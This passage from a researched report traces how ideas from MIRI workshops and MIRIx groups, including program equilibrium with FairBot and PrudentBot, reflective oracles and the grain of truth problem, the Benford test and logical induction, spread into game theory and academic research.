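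Herrmann took part of his question from MIRI's researchers and his methods from philosophy. He credits Demski and Garrabrant with the idea of an embedded agent, and he gives two reasons for his definition of naturalism. One is its connection to their problem, and the other comes from the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars, who wanted to reconcile our everyday picture of ourselves with the scientific one. In his acknowledgments, Herrmann thanks the Long-Term Future Fund, which supported the thesis, and his committee, which included the decision theorists Brian Skyrms and James Joyce, but he does not mention the summer program there.

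Herrmann also left out much of what interested them. He deliberately studies ideal reasoners instead of limited ones, to treat the problem of self-description separately. Austerity also makes it hard to ask what would happen if something the agent considers impossible were true. MIRI's own functional decision theory requires answers to such questions, so Herrmann's approach fits poorly with it.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a jointly written forum post, has since brought his terms back to the community where the question began. It uses richness and austerity to recommend the Jeffrey–Bolker theory to people who work on embedded agency. The post calls the theory a useful starting point, without claiming that it solves the whole problem. One reader doubted that Savage's theory is so limited, and thought that broader definitions of states, acts or outcomes could make it rich enough.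 The reader also suspected that the Jeffrey–Bolker theory requires more of an agent, which must have preferences over a much more structured set of objects.

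## Which ideas did they take into game theory?

People who attended MIRI's workshops took two main results into game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. One shows how computer programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even if they are not identical. It grew out of the April 2013 workshop, though its central proof is older. The other is about players who must learn how their opponents behave. Jan Leike, who attended two workshops, obtained it with two MIRI researchers and made it the high point of his doctoral thesis.

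### A dilemma between programs

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) uses these payoffs:

| | They cooperate | They defect |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 each | 0 for you, 3 for them |
| You defect | 3 for you, 0 for them | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 1 by defecting, and the other player loses 2. Under standard theory, both players should therefore defect if they meet only once, and they get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating.

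Suppose that the players are computer programs and that each receives the other's source code before it chooses. You write one of the programs and keep whatever it wins. Game theorists have known since the 1980s that you can do better than submitting DefectBot, which always defects. J. V. Howard and R. Preston McAfee each described a program, now called CliqueBot, that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the general idea of a program equilibrium, a pair of programs such that neither author would gain by submitting a different one. Two CliqueBots are an example, because if you replaced yours, the other would defect and you would get at most 1.

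Adding a comment to one copy of CliqueBot's code is enough to make both copies defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent to see what it will do, but if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes.

FairBot instead searches for a proof, from the usual axioms of arithmetic, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as those axioms prove nothing false, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

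It is harder to see what two FairBots will do. Each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so it seems neither can go first. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and they all either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

The two programs cooperate. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) prove this in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, and their proof works even if different people wrote the two FairBots. Let A be the statement "FairBot 1 cooperates with FairBot 2" and B the statement "FairBot 2 cooperates with FairBot 1". As before, □ means "the axioms prove".

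1. FairBot 2 cooperates if it can prove A, so □A → B. In the same way, □B → A.
2. Together these give (□A and □B) → (A and B).
3. Anyone who can prove "A and B" can prove each part, so □(A and B) → (□A and □B).
4. Steps 2 and 3 give □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. The axioms of arithmetic are strong enough to prove step 4. By Löb's theorem, they therefore prove "A and B".

Each FairBot can find this proof, so both cooperate. Löb's theorem helps here, although it prevents a system from proving that an equally strong successor is sound.

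FairBot's definition treats mutual cooperation and mutual defection differently, though both look equally consistent. FairBot cooperates only if it finds a proof, and otherwise defects. Arithmetic cannot prove that such a search will fail. An inconsistent system proves every statement, so a proof that some statement is unprovable would also prove the system consistent, and arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency.

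### What the April workshop added

FairBot and this proof came from MIRI's wider circle rather than from its workshops. FairBot appeared in a LessWrong post in 2010. Barasz and colleagues credit the proof to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev, whose only listed workshop was in September 2013. MIRI held a meeting on decision theory in March 2010, and Slepnev was among the main contributors to the mailing list that grew out of it.

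Patrick LaVictoire had also worked on the problem before April 2013. He wanted to fix a weakness in FairBot, which cooperates even with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone. FairBot gets 2 in that match and could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues argue against this generosity by pointing out that anything whose behavior doesn't depend on your choices is a CooperateBot or a DefectBot. Their deliberately silly example is a cold virus that could have mutated into something worse and didn't, which nobody thinks they should repay by infecting their friends.

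LaVictoire's earlier program, Masquerade, avoided this weakness but did not cooperate with the original FairBot. According to his announcement of the MIRI workshop's results, the group defined a class of programs called modal agents, whose choices depend only on what can be proved about how the opponent treats them and certain simpler programs. With provability logic, the outcome of a match between two such agents can be calculated without searching for proofs. Mihály Bárász and Marcello Herreshoff wrote software to do this calculation, and the group needed it to find a better program than Masquerade.

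They designed a program called PrudentBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it and defects against DefectBot. It defects against CooperateBot, which cooperates even with DefectBot.

For that test, PrudentBot needs one more axiom, stating that arithmetic is consistent. When the opponent is FairBot, PrudentBot has to show that FairBot defects against DefectBot. To do so, it must rule out that FairBot finds a proof that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, so such a proof could exist only if arithmetic were inconsistent.

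The next table gives each program's winnings against five opponents.

| Your program | CooperateBot | DefectBot | An exact copy | A rewritten copy | FairBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

PrudentBot has to check how its opponent plays against a third program. Barasz and colleagues proved that a modal agent that checks only how the opponent plays against it cannot both cooperate with FairBot and defect against CooperateBot. In both matches it can prove that the opponent will cooperate, and it has no other information to tell the two opponents apart.

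No program, including PrudentBot, can be the best against every opponent, since someone can always write an opponent that punishes a particular feature of its code. A reader of the MIRI announcement found a less contrived case, a ladder of opponents with CooperateBot at the bottom. Each opponent above it simulates your program against the opponent one rung below and copies your program's move. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot, so the next opponent defects against PrudentBot, and so does every opponent above that. A program that started cooperating at some rung would lose a little there and do better against every opponent higher up.

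The authors did not think they had shown that rational agents will cooperate in real dilemmas. Real agents can rarely exchange source code with perfect reliability, and the proofs might take impossibly long to find. They also warned against applying the theorems directly to people, or even to governments and companies.

The six authors developed the project at MIRI's April workshop and thanked MIRI for its hospitality there. By the time LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) presented a version at a workshop of AAAI, a large AI conference, Christiano was the only author with a university address.

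### Proofs of limited length

The agents in this paper can search through infinitely many proofs, which no computer can do. Barasz and colleagues expected their theorems to hold for programs with a large enough limit on proof length. Critch had attended the July 2013 workshop and commented on their paper. He proved this for programs like FairBot after joining MIRI's staff in September 2015.

Critch writes □ₖP for "P has a proof of at most k characters". He counts characters because a proof of three lines is of little use if one line is too long for any computer to store. FairBotₖ considers only proofs within this limit. His version of Löb's theorem concerns a statement p(k) about a number k, and a length limit f(k) that grows with k:

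If the system proves that □_f(k) p(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold.

Let p(k) be the statement "FairBotₖ cooperates with a copy of itself". If a proof of p(k) with at most k characters exists, FairBotₖ finds it and cooperates, so the condition holds with f(k) = k. Two copies of FairBotₖ therefore cooperate when k is large enough. When k is very small, they defect because they cannot complete any useful proof.

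The theorem assumes that the proof system can represent every computable function, write a number k in roughly log k symbols (as binary notation does), and use abbreviations. It also places a condition on how much longer a proof becomes when one turns it into a proof that the first proof exists. Critch thought that in a well-designed system the second proof's length would grow only in proportion to the first's, in which case f(k) need only grow faster than log k.

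Critch's theorem guarantees that a threshold exists but gives no figure for it. He also limits the length of proofs, not the time needed to find them. A program that tried every text of up to k characters would take time exponential in k, so practical versions would need a much better way of searching.

The result extends beyond copies of FairBot. Critch calls an agent fair if it cooperates whenever it finds, within its limit, a proof that its opponent will cooperate. Any two fair agents cooperate, even if one is much more complicated than the other, provided their limits are high enough and rise fast enough with the length of the opponent's code.

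He also used FairBot to criticise causal decision theory. Suppose two FairBots run in separate rooms and print their choices at the same moment. One has already proved that the other will cooperate, and nothing it prints can now affect the other's choice. A causal agent would defect to get the payoff of 3. But no program can get 3 from FairBot, because FairBot would never have found a proof that a program that defects will cooperate. Functional decision theory was meant to handle cases like this.

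Critch wrote that Christiano's belief that such a result should exist strongly influenced his decision to look for one. Malo Bourgon (2016), reviewing MIRI's research from the previous year, called the result a useful confirmation of what MIRI already had strong reason to believe. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the paper in 2019.

### Open-source game theory

After leaving MIRI, Critch continued this work with colleagues at Berkeley. In 2022 he, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell released "Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs: Surprises and problems in open-source game theory". Open-source game theory is the study of games between agents that can inspect each other's workings.

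Löb's theorem can also produce uncooperative outcomes. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other will defect, and otherwise cooperate, they will defect against each other. This follows from the same five steps as the FairBot proof, with A and B now standing for "program 1 defects" and "program 2 defects". The programs defect even though their rule sounds more trusting than FairBot's, since they cooperate unless they find evidence against their opponent.

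Of the three authors, Critch had the longest involvement with MIRI's work on the subject. According to MIRI's lists, Dennis attended only one weekend workshop. Russell became an adviser to MIRI in 2015 and spoke at its colloquium in 2016.

Caspar Oesterheld found a way to make simulation work in his paper "Robust program equilibrium". His program cooperates outright with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one of them cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies that move. If ε is 5%, this takes 20 steps on average. With the same ε and Critch's payoffs, DefectBot gets 1.1 on average against this program, while CooperateBot gets 2. Unlike FairBot, the program needs no theorem prover, but an opponent can occasionally exploit it.

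In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026), Daniel Filan, a former workshop participant, interviews Oesterheld about this paper and a later one, "Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria", which Oesterheld wrote with Emery Cooper and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. Oesterheld, Cooper and Conitzer do not appear on MIRI's workshop lists. They could still have been summer fellows, but their choice of subject is no evidence of that, because any game theorist could have read Tennenholtz's work.

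Vojtěch Kovařík, a game theorist and 2019 summer fellow, has also worked with Oesterheld and Conitzer on games with simulation. He and Nisan Stiennon, who attended the 2013 workshops, commented on *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022). The paper cites the robust cooperation paper and Critch's journal article, as well as Howard and McAfee. In this literature, people who attended MIRI's programs work with people who apparently did not, and they draw on the same references, some from MIRI and some older.

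FairBot is still in use. An appendix to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats the argument from Löb's theorem that two FairBots form a program equilibrium.

### The grain of truth problem

Programs that exchange source code know exactly whom they are playing. Most players do not, and have to learn from what their opponents do.

Suppose two players play the same game repeatedly. Each starts with a list of strategies the other might be using, gives each one a probability, and updates the probabilities after every round. Each then plays whatever is best given these beliefs. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that such players come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone. Their theorem requires each player's beliefs to contain a "grain of truth", meaning that they give some positive probability,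 however small, to the strategy the other is really using.

This condition is hard to meet because the other player is also learning and choosing the best response, and that behaviour must itself be on the list. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example in which the condition is met. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the list contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect forever", plus the one that never defects first. The best response to any beliefs about this list is also on the list. Two players who respond this way will either cooperate forever or, from some round on, defect forever.

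Adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, is enough to break this, because the best response may then be a strategy not on the list. Longer lists usually have the same problem. A player who considers every computable strategy has to do calculations that no computable strategy can do, so the player's own strategy is missing from the opponent's list. In 2009, Marcus Hutter, who became Leike's doctoral supervisor, had listed finding a large class of strategies without this defect as an open problem.

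### Reflective oracles

The solution uses a device that MIRI's researchers had invented for a related puzzle. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, consider matching pennies, a game in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second if they differ. If both players are ordinary programs and each can perfectly predict the other, no outcome is possible. If the first chooses heads, the second predicts this and chooses tails, but then the first predicts that and chooses tails as well.

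A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the same oracle. Given a program M and a fraction p, it answers as follows:

- It returns 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p.
- It returns 0 if M outputs 1 with probability less than p.
- If the probability is exactly p, it may return either answer at random.

The third rule prevents a contradiction. A program could ask the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above one half, and then output the opposite of the answer. If the probability were above one half, the oracle would return 1 and the program would always output 0. If it were below one half, the program would always output 1. So the probability must be exactly one half, and the oracle answers at random.

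The probabilities in MIRI's 2012 result avoid paradox in much the same way, by leaving exact values open. In his doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) notes that Taylor and Fallenstein developed reflective oracles from Christiano's ideas in that earlier work.

An agent with two possible actions can use the oracle to choose between them. Let u(1) and u(0) be the expected value of each action, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

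[u(1) − u(0) + 1] / 2

This value is above one half exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether the value is above one half and acts on the answer. It doesn't have to simulate its opponent, so no endless loop can start.

If action 1 in matching pennies is heads, and the second player chooses heads with probability q, then heads is worth q to the first player and tails is worth 1 − q. The formula gives q, so the first player always chooses heads if q is above one half and tails if it is below. The second player does the reverse. Their choices can be consistent only if both choose heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.

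Fallenstein and colleagues proved that agents of this kind always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that leads to it. Game theorists normally start with a list of players who can each randomise, but here the players are ordinary parts of the environment and the randomness comes from the oracle. All the players must use the same oracle, so if a game has several equilibria, the oracle determines which one they play. The theory therefore leaves out much of what makes coordination difficult in practice.

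### From the oracle to a thesis

Leike and colleagues considered the class of all environments that a program can produce with coin flips and a reflective oracle. A player's environment includes the other players. Their argument has three steps:

1. Take a player's beliefs, which are a weighted mixture of all the environments in the class. A program with the oracle can calculate this mixture, so it belongs to the class too.
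2. For any environment in the class, a program with the oracle can always find the better of two actions, using the method above. The best strategy therefore needs nothing more than the oracle.
3. A player who acts in the best way on such beliefs is thus one of the things the beliefs cover. Every player gives some probability to every other player's strategy.

Reflective oracles are imaginary, but a computer can approximate one. Fallenstein and colleagues had proved only that such oracles exist mathematically. Leike and colleagues describe a procedure that writes down provisional answers to the first k questions, checks them for consistency, then moves on to more questions and greater precision. If it can't continue consistently, it goes back and changes earlier answers. Each answer eventually stops changing, but there is no way to tell when it has.

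Kalai and Lehrer proved that players with such beliefs approach an equilibrium in any repeated game whose rules they know. If the players also have to learn the rules, they may never approach one. In one example, the first player in matching pennies repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always chooses heads. Either could easily do better by playing differently, but neither tries to if each starts out almost certain that any change will bring zero reward forever.

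Players can avoid this trap by using Thompson sampling. Each player picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, acts for a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes them experiment enough to learn how the game works. Leike and colleagues proved that if all players do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly optimal response approaches 1. This holds only for situations the players reach, since they learn nothing about the others. The researchers called their solution "purely theoretical" but hoped practical methods would follow.

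They presented it in 2016 at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a long-established academic meeting. The same material fills the last chapter before the conclusion of Leike's thesis. According to Leike, Fallenstein sketched the proof that a computer can approximate a reflective oracle, and Leike worked it out. He describes the rest of the chapter as his own work, apart from the oracles themselves and minor editing. The work builds on Hutter's general theory of learning agents, and Leike had proved the key fact about Thompson sampling with Hutter and two other researchers. Most of the thesis deals with the limits of Hutter's theory and does not depend on MIRI's work.

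Even so, this is the clearest case in game theory of an attendee taking an idea from MIRI into a doctorate. Leike attended two workshops, in November 2013 and June 2015, and Fallenstein was at both. None of the lists includes both Leike and Jessica Taylor. The first papers on reflective oracles date from 2015, so Leike is very unlikely to have learned the finished theory at his first workshop. He more likely found a future co-author there. In his thesis, he also thanks MIRI for helping to pay for his travel.

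Researchers are still extending the result. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) constructs a class of strategies that contains a grain of truth for every game a computer can represent, including games in which players move in sequence. Some of these strategies approach an equilibrium even when the players do not know the game. A computer can still only approximate the strategies.

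## What did the local MIRIx groups contribute?

The best-documented result of the MIRIx program is a conference paper from the Los Angeles group on how a program should guess at mathematical facts it has no time to work out. Scott Garrabrant, who helped found the group, went on from this problem to logical induction, MIRI's main theory of logical uncertainty. He found the central idea of that theory only after joining MIRI's staff, so the group deserves credit mainly for posing the problem.

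### How the groups began

The idea for MIRIx came from outside MIRI, in Los Angeles. In 2013 Garrabrant was a doctoral student at UCLA, working alone on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. That December he described his approach to Abram Demski, whom he knew only as a smart person from the local LessWrong meetup. Demski had already published on the same problem and had attended MIRI's July workshop. Garrabrant wrote in *History of the Development of Logical Induction* that Demski turned out to be almost the only other person attempting it. They started the first group in April 2014, before Garrabrant had contacted MIRI, even to apply for a workshop.

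He, Demski and a few others wanted to run events like MIRI's, and at first they called them something like "mini MIRI workshops". MIRI asked them not to use that name, because it suggested that MIRI was in charge. It proposed "MIRIx" instead, by analogy with TEDx, the name TED licenses to people who organise their own local talks.

At the end of May, MIRI (2014) opened the MIRIx program to other organisers and let them choose the subject and format. According to Malo Bourgon, it sponsored 36 MIRIx events in 2015, six times the number of its own research workshops that year.

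MIRI's research team later wrote a manual for the groups, the Alignment Research Field Guide. It recommends starting with one or two partners and inviting three to six more people once the work is going well. The group should then elect a president. In any conversation, one person should try to explain an idea while another tries to understand it. The guide also advises organisers to spend more on food than they first think of spending, because hunger makes it harder to think.

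The guide's main advice is to begin with one's own questions and read papers only when those questions require it. Doctoral students usually read the literature first, because they have to know what others have done before they can claim a new result. Starting with questions gets people to original work sooner but makes them more likely to rediscover old results. Garrabrant's first proposal illustrates this risk. Demski suspected it was either wrong or equivalent to his own, and Garrabrant later agreed that Demski's was better.

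### The Benford test

The group spent its first months on Garrabrant's proposal, then gave it up because an observation could sometimes make a probability fall drastically. In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed the probability that a very late digit of a number is 0. Soon afterwards he gave the group a new project, which he called the Benford test.

The Benford test is named after Benford's law. In many collections of numbers, the first digit is d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), so about 30% begin with 1 and only about 5% begin with 9. Mathematicians have proved that the powers of 3 follow this law. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and The Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2015) uses a sequence of powers of 3 that grows very fast. The first term is 27 and the second is 3²⁷, or about 7.6 trillion. The third is 3 to the power of 3 to the power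 of 3 and so on, with about 7.6 trillion threes, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit.

The statement that this number begins with 1 is either true or false, but the only reasonable quick estimate of its probability is log₁₀(2), or about 30.1%. A program passes the test if its answers approach that figure for later and later terms while its running time stays within a set limit.

A programmer could cheat by writing 0.30103 into the code. The authors therefore defined a general version, which covers every sequence of statements that a program can recognise quickly and whose truth looks like the tosses of a biased coin. To make "looks like" precise, they let any other quick program pick out some of the statements. Let r be the share of true statements among the first m that it picks, and K the program's length in bits. The sequence counts as coin-like with probability p if there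 is a constant c such that, for every such program and every m from 3 upwards,

|r − p| < c × K × √(log log m) / √m

Real coin tosses would almost certainly meet this condition. The condition would fail if a short program could pick out part of the sequence in which, say, half the statements were true, because 30% would no longer be the best guess for those statements.

For each statement, the algorithm that passes the general test searches, roughly, for a short program that describes a class containing the statement, and for a probability that fits the members of the class it has had time to prove or disprove. It also runs other short programs to look for a part of the class where the probability is different. People reason in much the same way when they give a statement a 25% chance of being true because a quarter of similar statements have turned out true.

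For about six months, the group failed to find such an algorithm. Garrabrant found one that he called "really hacky and ugly" in March 2015, though he does not record whether he was at a meeting at the time.

He, Siddharth Bhaskar and Evan Lloyd gave UCLA as an affiliation on the paper, and Demski gave the University of Southern California. The published version, *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016), adds Tsvi Benson-Tilsen of Berkeley as an author. MIRI (2016) reported that Lloyd presented it for the Los Angeles group at a conference on artificial general intelligence in New York that July. The group, which began with no supervisor and no budget of its own, had produced a refereed paper in just over two years.

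The forum post *The Bayes Score Meliorizer* describes an idea from one of the group's meetings, a contest between randomly chosen programs that assign probabilities to statements. The first program starts as "king". The nth program dethrones the current king if, on the settled statements both have judged, the product of its probabilities for the correct answers is at least n times the king's. The group was excited until it realised that the method did little better than the existing one. But a contest that rewards programs for putting more probability on the right answers is already close to a betting market, which became the basis of logical induction.

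### From the test to logical induction

The Benford paper ends with an open problem. Its algorithm is good at spotting regularities, but its probabilities need not be consistent with each other. It might give two statements 60% each even when they cannot both be true, and it might never settle on a probability for a statement that nobody can prove or disprove. Demski's 2012 method produces probabilities that eventually obey the laws of probability, but it isn't designed to make good guesses before then.

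Bourgon thought dividing logical uncertainty into these two problems was probably MIRI's most important research advance of 2015. MIRI had a separate algorithm for each problem, and the two algorithms seemed incompatible. Garrabrant's account shows where he took each step towards combining them.

| Date | Step | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| April 2014 | Garrabrant and Demski start working on his first proposal as a group | MIRIx, Los Angeles |
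| August 2014 | They discuss very late digits with MIRI's researchers | MIRI |
| After August 2014 | Garrabrant proposes the Benford test, and the group tries to pass it | MIRIx, Los Angeles |
| March 2015 | He finds an algorithm that passes | Not recorded |
| July 2015 | He defines "inductive coherence", a step towards combining the two approaches | Summer fellows program |
| November 2015 | He presents a cleaner algorithm for the test | Seminar in Berkeley |
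| February 2016 | He finds the central idea of logical induction | On his way to work at MIRI |

On that walk, Garrabrant realized that both problems could be described in terms of a gambler who starts with limited money, sees the program's probabilities each day and bets whenever they like. One kind of gambler can win without limit if the program fails the Benford test, and another kind can if its probabilities never become consistent. A program that lets no such gambler win without limit therefore solves both problems. He and Jessica Taylor proved the same day that such a program exists, and MIRI's researchers spent the next six months tidying the theory.

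The Los Angeles group contributed the Benford test and the first algorithm to pass it. It also brought Garrabrant to MIRI. He asked for a summer job there because he knew the algorithm would be tedious to write up, but became a contractor instead. Bourgon credited that year's workshops and fellows program with leading to Garrabrant's job offer, but Garrabrant attended them after he had become a contractor. Still, the final paper's five authors (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Taylor) had all attended a MIRI workshop or the fellows program. Only Garrabrant is known to have belonged to the Los Angeles group.

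### Market prices for mathematical claims

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each mathematical statement has shares that are worth $1 each if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives a statement a probability of 70% one day, anyone can buy or sell its shares for 70 cents that day. Meanwhile, a slow, mechanical process publishes theorems. By day n, for example, it might have published every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

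Traders are programs that decide each day what to buy and sell, with running time at most polynomial in the number of days. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains do not. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such trader can exploit its prices.

This condition weakens an old argument for the laws of probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that if your probabilities break those laws, a bookmaker can offer you a "Dutch book", a set of bets on which you lose whatever happens. But a bookmaker who knows a theorem that you haven't worked out can do the same, so to be completely safe you would have to know all of mathematics. A logical inductor only has to withstand bookmakers whose computing time is also limited.

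For example, take for each day n the statement that a certain digit of π is a 7, where the digit's position grows so fast with n that nobody can compute the digit for a very long time. Suppose the market keeps pricing these statements at 15 cents. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, a trader who sells one share of each receives 15 cents per share and eventually pays out 10 cents on average. To limit its possible losses, the trader has to wait for some bets to be settled before making more, but its profit still grows forever. If the price stays at 5 cents, a trader can profit by buying. The price on day n must therefore approach 10 cents.

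This assumes that no efficient trader can predict the digits better than chance. If one could, it would make money until the prices reflected its method. Once the slow process works out a digit, the price of the statement about that digit goes to $1 or $0.

Similar trades make the prices consistent with one another. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, and the market prices the three possibilities at 40, 40 and 30 cents. A trader can sell one share of each for $1.10 and will have to pay out only $1. The prices must therefore eventually add up to $1, even if nobody has had time to run the program. A price that swung between 40 and 60 cents forever would also give traders a profit, since they could keep buying low and selling high.

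Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved. If shares paid out only on proof, shares in such a statement and in its opposite would both be worth nothing. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains how logical induction avoids this. A trader's shares are valued under every assignment of true or false to statements that is consistent, by simple logic, with the theorems published so far. In each assignment, either the statement or its opposite is true, so the two shares are together worth $1.

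Logical inductors also learn to believe theorems before proofs of them are found. If someone can quickly write down a series of theorems that take longer and longer to prove, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1, however far off its proof is. "Logical Induction" compares this to the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan, who often stated results without proof. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably believe the next one before verifying it.

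A market also has to price statements about its own prices, such as "the price of this statement is below 50 cents." If traders bought this statement whenever its price was below 50 cents and sold it at 50 cents or above, the market could not settle on a price. Each trader's orders must therefore change smoothly with the price, so that the trader neither buys nor sells at some price in between. Taylor suggested this requirement, drawing on a similar step in the theory of reflective oracles.

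The same requirement makes it possible to build a logical inductor. For any single trader, a program can find prices at which that trader would not trade. The algorithm combines the traders into one "supertrader", includes more of them each day, and sets prices at which the supertrader would not trade.

"Logical Induction" lists 17 properties that writers have wanted from a theory of logical uncertainty and shows that its algorithm has 12. Demski and Will Sawin's 2013 result meant that the algorithm could not have one of the others, the ability to become certain of every true general law after seeing enough examples.

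The authors call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, and its guarantees hold only eventually, with no useful limit on how long that may take. A logical inductor could price every far digit of π at 90 cents for a billion years and still meet the definition. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do. An engineer therefore cannot use the theory to determine what a particular system will be unable to work out.

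### What universities did with it

MIRI released *Logical Induction*, which runs to about 130 pages, in September 2016. A short version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, appeared the next year in the proceedings of Theoretical Aspects of Rationality and Knowledge, an academic conference for computer scientists, philosophers and economists. People at the University of Cambridge gave at least two talks on the theory, "Logical Induction" and "Logical Uncertainty".

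The most substantial later work from a university appeared at the same conference in 2023. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon University wrote it with Demski, who by then worked at MIRI. They wanted a theory of how to choose, whereas logical induction is only about what to believe. Garrabrant had pointed out in 2017 that an agent can't simply take the action that a logical inductor predicts will turn out best, because the agent also needs sensible beliefs about what would happen if it took actions that it doesn't take.

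Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the problem by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. The agent faces one decision after another and considers a list of hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward, and the agent makes its own estimate of what it will get. Two rules apply:

- In the long run, the agent's estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards.
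- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's estimate, the agent must keep testing it, and may go on rejecting it only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises.

Suppose that in each round the agent can take a fixed sum between 0 and 1, or a bet that pays 1 if a distant binary digit of π is 1 and nothing otherwise. One hypothesis always recommends the fixed sum and promises that amount, so its promise is always met. Another always recommends the bet and promises slightly less than one half. If nobody can predict the digits, the bet pays one half on average, so this hypothesis does better than it promises. The agent cannot keep rejecting either hypothesis. Its estimate must therefore rise to at least the fixed sum or one half, whichever is larger, and under the first rule it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by taking the bet when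 the fixed sum is below one half and refusing it when the sum is higher.

An agent of this kind can run on a computer. In each round, hypotheses bid in an auction for the right to decide. The winner pays its bid and keeps the reward, so a hypothesis that bids too much runs out of money.

Two such agents can learn to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, even though each cares only about its reward in the current round. They can also settle on many other outcomes, including ones close to mutual defection, so the theory does not show that cooperation is likely. Oesterheld and colleagues say logical induction partly inspired their work, but they do not derive their theory from it. They suspect that one could build their agents from logical inductors that randomise.

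Mathematicians outside MIRI's circle have also begun to recommend the subject to one another. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey inviting colleagues to work on AI safety, starts from FairBot, a program that cooperates only once it has proved that its opponent will. Because a program facing an unfamiliar opponent may need to act before it finds any proof, Levine offers logical induction as one precise way to estimate how likely cooperation is.

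### The other groups

Other MIRIx groups are much harder to connect to particular results. MIRI's last list gives contacts for the 15 groups but no other members, meetings or papers. By then the Los Angeles contact was Alex Mennen, one of MIRI's 2018 interns, so the group outlasted Garrabrant's move to Berkeley.

Several other contacts also did research. Tom Everitt, the contact in Canberra, studied at the Australian National University, and Vladimir Mikulik, the contact in Oxford, was a summer fellow in 2018. Both later worked on the safety of learning systems. Tomáš Gavenčiak was the contact in Prague. The list doesn't show whether any of their work began at a group's meetings.

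By early 2016, Vanessa Kosoy, one of two contacts in Tel Aviv, had produced a large body of work on logical uncertainty, separate from Garrabrant's. It concerned "optimal estimators", and Kosoy had posted much of it on a forum for MIRI's researchers and collaborators but had not formally published it. But Kosoy was also a paid MIRI research associate, and Bourgon describes the work as part of that role, without mentioning the Tel Aviv group.

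Some MIRIx events were very different from reading groups. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) hosted a MIRIx workshop to discuss which technical problems AI safety researchers should work on. According to FHI, attendees included the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, MIRI researcher Katja Grace, and Paul Christiano. Most of them already worked on the subject professionally, so the workshop did little to bring in new people.

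## Which ideas reached doctoral work in machine learning?

Three lines of research connect MIRI's events to doctoral work in machine learning. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, a graduate student at Berkeley, modelled corrigibility as a simple game that other researchers could analyse. Alex Turner wrote a dissertation on AI systems that avoid gaining power. Joar Skalse helped write "Risks from Learned Optimization" and then studied faulty reward functions at Oxford. Skalse is probably the only one of the three who met his first co-authors through a MIRI program. Hadfield-Menell and Turner came to MIRI's events from Berkeley, and Hadfield-Menell brought ideas with him.

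### The turn towards machine learning

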